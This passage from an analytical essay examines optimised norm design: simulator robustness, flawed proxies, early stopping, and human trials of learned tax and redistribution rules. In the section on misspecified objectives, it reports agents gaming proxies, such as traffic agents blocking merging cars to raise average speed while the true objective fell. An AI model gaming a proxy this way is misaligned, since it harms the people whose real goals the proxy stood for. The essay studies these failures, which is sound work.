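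Caution can also be a mistake if real conditions are better than the simulated ones. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) trained investment programs on a simulated stock index and tested them on the real S&P 500. The robust programs had smaller peak-to-trough losses than the ordinary one, but taking risks earned higher returns in the real market than in the simulated one, so investing too little was costly. A tax planner that prepares for mass evasion could likewise spend heavily on inspectors that a law-abiding population doesn't need.

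The usual method, which draws one version of the simulator at random for each run, can fail for planners that adjust the rules over time. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) points out that an adaptive policy can gradually infer which version it is in and specialise, so it loses its robustness to later changes. The paper instead builds simulators in which the uncertainty never fades, and reports strong results on real financial data. The usual method is adequate for fixed norms, such as a fixed tax schedule, because they cannot specialise in this way. The AI Economist could be affected because it sets new taxes every year.

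Another approach is to improve the simulator. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* trains it through a contest in which one side looks for the policy whose real and simulated results differ most, and the other corrects the simulator to reduce that difference. This requires data on how policies perform in reality, which is easier to collect for a robot than for a country's tax system.

Testing finished norms in simulators that other people built takes less work. Rawat describes an interest-rate rule that Hinterlang and Taenzer trained in a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1987 to 2007. They then tested the rule in eleven other economic models, where inflation and output varied less than under standard rules. This is fairly good evidence that the rule doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but economic models share many assumptions, so all eleven could be wrong in the same way.

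### A measure that leaves something out

Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the tax schedule tuned for fairness impoverishes many law-abiding agents. The simulator predicts these losses, so the fault lies in the value function, which counts only how many evaders end up poorest.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses such omissions mathematically. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, continued optimisation drives the omitted attributes towards their lowest possible levels and can leave people worse off than at the start.

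In a small example, a border authority has 100 officers. Travellers benefit from security checks and from help with their papers, and the total benefit is $\sqrt{\text{officers on checks}} + \sqrt{\text{officers helping}}$. The proxy includes only the first term. At first, 20 officers do checks, 20 help travellers, and 60 do unnecessary paperwork.

| Officers on checks | Officers helping | Proxy | Total benefit |
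|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | **10.0** | 10.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | **14.1** |

Optimisation first moves the idle officers to checks, which raises both the proxy and the total benefit. After that, the proxy can rise only if officers stop helping travellers, which lowers the total benefit, and this loss cannot be predicted from the early gains.

A stronger optimiser can do more harm with the same flawed objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents of varying capability trained on flawed objectives. In a traffic simulator, the proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Large neural networks learned to stop the cars they controlled from merging onto a highway, which kept the traffic there fast while the cars on the ramp waited. In a pandemic simulator, one proxy left out the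 political damage from restrictions. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective, and in some cases the true score fell abruptly once capability passed a threshold. A designer who switches to a better search algorithm may therefore need to recheck a value function that worked well with a weaker one.

Optimisation can also harm the true objective when the measure is sound. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors in a simulator's state transitions from errors in its rewards, but notes that the first can cause the second. For example, the count of poor evaders might be a reasonable measure when there are ten habitual cheats, but a bad one once half the population starts to evade.

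### When is a correlated proxy safe?

Designers often defend a proxy by showing that it correlates with what they care about. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, show how little this guarantees once behaviour changes. Applied to norms, their result compares the situations that arise under the current rules with those under new ones. If the proxy $P$ and the true objective $U$ have a positive correlation $r$ under the current rules, then

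$$\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is the change in the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the current rules, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of situations changes.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and new norms raise the proxy by two standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 6.25, the true objective must improve by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 16, it could fall by 0.5. If the new norms produce situations that never occur under the old ones, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the correlation no longer guarantees any limit on how far the true objective could fall. This could easily happen if a country with moderate taxes introduced a rate of 72%.

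The formula gives a reason to subtract a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$ from the proxy. In tests that included traffic and pandemic simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues found that this worked better than the more common penalty on changes in individual actions. Staying close to known rules also helps when the simulator is wrong, because a simulator is usually most accurate near the conditions its data came from. The drawback is that the search will reject a very different norm system even if it would be much better. If the current rules are bad, the penalty keeps the new ones close to them.

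### Stopping early and checking other values

Stopping the search early limits the damage from all three faults, because trying fewer candidates gives less chance of finding one that scores well through luck or through errors in the simulator or the proxy. In the tax model, the program stopped at a threshold of 0.9, so it didn't search further for norms that would move the last few evaders into the poorest group. In the border example, the best stopping point is 80 officers doing checks, but the proxy alone doesn't show this because it keeps rising.

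To know when to stop, a designer needs measures that the search does not optimise. For the tax model, one such measure could be the largest average loss for any law-abiding group. In the first-round figures given earlier, this loss is 52% of wealth under the fairness schedule and 16% under the equality schedule, in both cases for the richest group. A designer who had expected fairness to mean punishing cheats would see from the 52% loss that something was wrong.

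Such a check takes almost no extra computation, since the simulations already contain the data. But if the designer keeps rejecting norms and searching again until the check looks good, it becomes part of what the process optimises and loses much of its value as a warning. It also works only for harms that somebody has thought to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting people revise the proxy during optimisation can lead to better results. The designer could then add harms that were missed at first, provided that people notice them and the search runs slowly enough to allow a response.

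### Are flawed methods still better than none?

People who write rules without a computer also rely on imperfect forecasts and incomplete measures. A minister who picks the most promising of three proposals is still subject to the optimiser's curse, though less severely. If the options are equally good, the overestimate is 0.85 standard errors with three options and 4.2 with 50,000. Optimised norms should therefore be compared with the rules that people would otherwise have chosen.

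On that comparison, a flawed optimiser can still be an improvement. At the border, maximising the proxy completely raises the total benefit from 8.9 to 10.0. By the planner's measure, the two workers are better off with a tax based on the wrong elasticity than with no tax. In the AI Economist's simulated world, the ordinary planner did better than no taxes for four of the five kinds of agents it had not trained on.

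It did worse against taxes that people had designed, beating the US federal schedule for only two of those five kinds of agents, while the robust planner beat that schedule for four. The taxpayers were simulated, and the planners were judged on the same welfare measure they had been trained on, which favours them. The case for using an imperfect proxy is strongest when existing rules are plainly wasteful, as at the border, and when a bad rule is easy to reverse. An auction site can withdraw a new fee within a day, but a tax that drives businesses abroad may do harm long after its repeal.

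## Have optimised rules been tested on people?

The robustness tests in the last section replaced one kind of simulated taxpayer with another, but a few researchers have tested learned rules on paid volunteers in online games. Others have run norm-selection programs on real civic data, though only after the decisions had been made.

### Taxing online workers

Zheng and colleagues recruited US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a version of the AI Economist's game. Each group of four was to play four five-minute games in random order: one without taxes, one with US federal rates, one with rates from the Saez formula, and one with a schedule the AI Economist had learned. Players received $5 plus a bonus that depended on their coins and labour in the game. They earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

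The researchers had to remove trade from the game for human players because they found no trading interface that people could use well enough. This matters because the planner's lead over the Saez formula in simulation came partly from the way taxes affected trade. Players also produced less than the simulated agents, so the researchers cut the income limits of the tax brackets to a third of their simulated values. They tested a single fixed tax schedule, called "Camelback" after its shape, whereas the simulated planner could set new rates every year.

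The main results come from two batches of games. In the first, with 58 participants, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US schedules on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no taxes was statistically significant. For the second, with 57 participants, Zheng and colleagues report a different measure, a sum of utilities that gives more weight to players with few coins. Camelback did significantly better than all three alternatives on this measure.

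These results are encouraging, but two choices in the analysis make them less reliable. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they attribute largely to connection problems and inactive players. But a bad tax can also lower production, so dropping these games could hide a real effect. In the first batch, they also compared results player by player. All four players in a game share the same equality and productivity, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

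Some human players blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated agents didn't learn to do this, probably because they profited from buying what others gathered. People played a version of the game without trade, which Zheng and colleagues think partly explains the blocking. The difference may therefore come from the changed game as well as from human nature.

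### A rule trained to win votes

The AI Economist's designers chose what the planner should maximise. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a study from the AI company DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained a planner to design a rule that players would vote for.

In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common fund. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule gives everyone an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others put in.

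The table compares three standard rules. It assumes that the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins and the three poorer players each contribute their 2 coins, so the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

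Each rule showed a weakness in a first experiment with 756 people. Under equal shares, contributions fell over time. Dividing the fund in proportion to the coins each player contributed kept contributions up but preserved the initial inequality. Dividing it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed encouraged the poorer players to give more, but not the richer one. In this example, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5.

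Training a planner directly on people would have taken too long and cost too much. Koster and colleagues therefore collected records of people playing under various rules and trained neural networks to imitate them. They also needed to predict votes, and found in pilot studies that the best predictor was a player's payout relative to the coins they received each round. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are a player's total relative payouts under rules A and B, the simulated player votes for A with probability

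$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

A player who receives 2 coins a round has a 67% chance of voting for rule A if it gives them one extra coin, but a player who receives 10 has only a 53% chance. The planner learned by trial and error to win as many of these simulated votes as possible.

Koster and colleagues then tested the learned rule on new participants from the UK and the US. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted on which rule to use for a few more paid rounds. The chance of playing under a rule again equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

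| Rival rule | People voting | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 740 | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 1,744 | 55% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

(The paper gives 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, but these add up to 3,260. Most of the gap is probably the 776 people in the first comparison, because the paper's overall total exceeds the sum of its parts by exactly that number.)

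Like the third standard rule, the learned rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It won 64.5% of the votes against the third rule when all players started with the same number of coins. When the initial inequality was greatest, and the poorer players started with only 2 or 4 coins, it won 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

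The comparison with self-interested simulated players is relevant to other work on learned rules, such as the AI Economist, whose agents were also trained only to maximise their own utility. When players started with unequal amounts, the planner trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all players started with equal amounts, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

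The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Unlike the learned rule, they could take earlier rounds into account, but they punished the richer player less than the rule did and gave the poorer players too little credit for generous contributions. Players didn't know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues note that some might have preferred the human if they had known.

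Optimising for votes is more democratic than optimising for a measure chosen by researchers, but a vote is not the same as a judgement about values. Players' votes closely followed their payouts, so the results mainly show that most players did better under the rule. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that a majority could exploit a minority, and suggest building protections into the objective. The richer player in this game could retaliate by withholding money, but a minority without such power would be easier to exploit.

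### Keeping a common pool alive

The next experiment in this line of work, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to managing a fishery. A shared pool starts with 200 units. In each round, a rule distributes units to four players, who keep some and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool is empty. The planner maximised the total amount that players kept over the whole game, with no reward for equality.

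The standard rules hand out the whole pool $R$ each round. Player $i$, who returned $c_i$ in the previous round, receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

With $w=1$ all players receive the same number of units, and with $w=0$ they receive units in proportion to what they returned. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule.

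| Rule | Someone still active at the end | All four still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ($w=1$) | 5% | 5% |
| Half and half ($w=0.5$) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional ($w=0$) | 60% | 0% |
| Learned rule | 65% | 55% |

(The paper describes the 55% as a share of the games that lasted, but this would not be a whole number of games, so it probably refers to all 40.)

Equal shares rewarded free riders, and the pool usually collapsed. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, and often only one player remained. Players under the learned rule kept about 150% more in total than players under the proportional rule, and their Gini index was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

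The learned rule also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer. It shared more equally when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues expressed this link between pool size and equal sharing as a simple formula, setting the weight on equal shares to $w=(R/200)^{22}$. The weight is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and less than 1% at 160.

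In a second experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the learned rule, with less inequality. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, a retrained planner earned players more than the formula but again with more inequality. Players preferred the formula, even though the planner was trained to maximise their total earnings, and rated it as fairer and easier to understand. The comparison of how easy they were to understand was uneven, because players were told how the formula worked but only what the planner's goal was.

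The learned rule's success doesn't seem to be due to players' inexperience. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule.

The simulated players also predicted how real people would fare under the simple formula, although their training data included no games that used it. This is some of the best evidence so far that a simulator fitted to human behaviour can predict the effects of a new rule, at least within the same game.

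### Newer trials

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the most direct follow-up from that year, is again a simulation, with players who share resources only with their neighbours in a network. In *What makes redistribution popular?*, Sun registered an experiment with people that ended in July 2026. It checks whether a model of voters' preferences can predict which redistribution policies are popular. A planner needs this kind of model, but the experiment does not test a rule that a planner has found.

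Another 2026 study shows why language models can't yet take the place of human participants. In a standard experiment, four people each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a common pot. Letting them punish each other at their own expense raises final contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the same option lowered language-model agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. A designer who tested sanctions only on these agents would wrongly conclude that sanctions don't work.

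### Barcelona's participatory budgets

Norm-selection programs have come closest to practical use in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Barcelona does this on the online platform Decidim. In *Optimising participatory budget allocation*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2019) adapted their integer program by replacing norms with projects and value scores with votes. The city council partly funded the work.

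They applied the program to votes from pilot schemes in two neighbourhoods, Eixample and Gràcia, in 2016 and 2017. The city had funded projects in order of votes and stopped at the first one it couldn't afford. The program instead looked for the affordable set of projects with the most total votes.

| | Eixample | Gràcia |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €500,000 | €150,000 |
| Votes for the projects funded | 3,000 | 1,062 |
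| Votes for the best affordable set | 3,199 | 1,164 |

In Eixample, the program dropped a €112,000 set of cultural activities and funded three cheaper projects instead. In Gràcia, the city could have got exactly the program's result without an optimiser, by skipping the eighth project and carrying on down the list. It stopped at the eighth with €9,000 left, but the ninth cost only €8,500.

The same applies to the largest gain that Serramia and colleagues report, for an imagined Eixample budget of €300,000. Optimisation raises the total from 1,531 votes to 2,629, but the city could get most of that gain, reaching 2,529 votes, if it simply skipped projects that are too expensive and continued down the list.

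These figures are also based on the assumption that residents would have voted the same way under a different counting rule. For example, voters who knew that cheap projects had an advantage might split a large proposal into several small ones.

In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) choose projects by seeking a compromise between people's votes and the government's values. They infer the government's priorities from the spending in its action plan and score each project against them. One of their methods maximises the product of the total score and the total votes. They argue that the elected government can represent people who didn't vote on the projects, since usually only 1% to 15% of the voting population takes part. But participatory budgets typically cover no more than a tenth of public spending, and this method would give the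 government back some control over that small share.

Both studies recalculated past decisions. The Universitat de Barcelona (2021) describes the project as exploring how AI could improve participatory decisions, and there is no sign that the city has used the program to allocate money. Even if the city did use it, the computation would be a small part of the process. Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026) describes a later round that had 1,982 proposals and lasted about a year and a half, including time for residents to debate them.

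*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes an algorithm that a community committee helped to design for distributing 380,000 Swiss francs. The algorithm gives voters and groups virtual budgets to spend on projects. The committee's values were used to judge the outcome rather than to choose it. Compared with funding the projects with the most points, the algorithm funded more and smaller projects and scored higher on those values overall. Some of this gain may reflect the bias towards quantity described earlier.

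### Correcting norms that are already in force

Even a well-tested rule may stop working when circumstances change. In *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2020) argue that designers can't write norms in advance that meet their objectives in every situation, so the system should revise its sanctions while it runs.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), an earlier version of the work, uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. The network learns from monitoring data how obeying or breaking a norm relates to meeting the system's objectives. The program then changes the sanction based on information about the agents' preferences.

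Suppose a city wants journeys without accidents or long delays. Drivers obey the speed limit on 60% of journeys. Of those journeys, 95% go well, compared with 70% of the rest, so 85% go well overall. If a higher fine raised compliance to 90%, the network would predict that 92.5% of journeys go well. If journeys went equally well whether or not drivers obeyed, a higher fine wouldn't help, and the city should change or drop the limit.

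This prediction can be wrong if careful drivers are more likely to obey and less likely to crash. Reckless drivers who slow down only because of the fine may still have more accidents than careful ones. The main advantage of learning from a running system is that the city would discover the error after raising the fine, and the program could revise the fine again.

A program can revise parts of a norm other than its sanctions. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use records of a system's behaviour to write and revise prohibitions that apply under certain conditions until a deadline.

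So far, the evidence for revising sanctions comes from a traffic simulator, where the method found good sanctions faster than searches that ignored the data. Revision also depends on a good measure of success. Ajmeri and colleagues observe that existing methods often revise norms only to make them more effective or better obeyed, without checking whether they still serve people's values.

### From small games to real policy

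Games with small real payments are useful for screening out rules that work poorly. They exposed the problems with the rule trained on self-interested players within ten rounds, at a cost of a few pounds per person. Researchers also control which rule each group plays under, so they can attribute differences to the rules more confidently than someone comparing two countries' taxes.

The size of an effect in a game is much harder to carry over to real policy. A tax year in the AI Economist's trial lasted 30 seconds, which left participants no time to retrain, emigrate, hire an accountant or lobby for a lower rate. In Koster and colleagues' voting game, chance decided who was rich, and people may resist redistribution more strongly when they believe they have earned their money. Participants in both DeepMind studies came only from the UK and the US, and Koster and colleagues don't know whether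 the results apply elsewhere.

Online platforms are a middle ground between games and national policy. Koster and colleagues suggest trying learned rules on auctions, queues in amusement parks and incentives in virtual communities, where experiments can be safe and data already exist. Rawat describes companies that already use reinforcement learning for recommendations, auctions and prices. These systems affect real people but mostly serve business goals. A platform could use the same infrastructure to test a norm meant to promote fairness, applying it to some communities for months while others keep the old rule.
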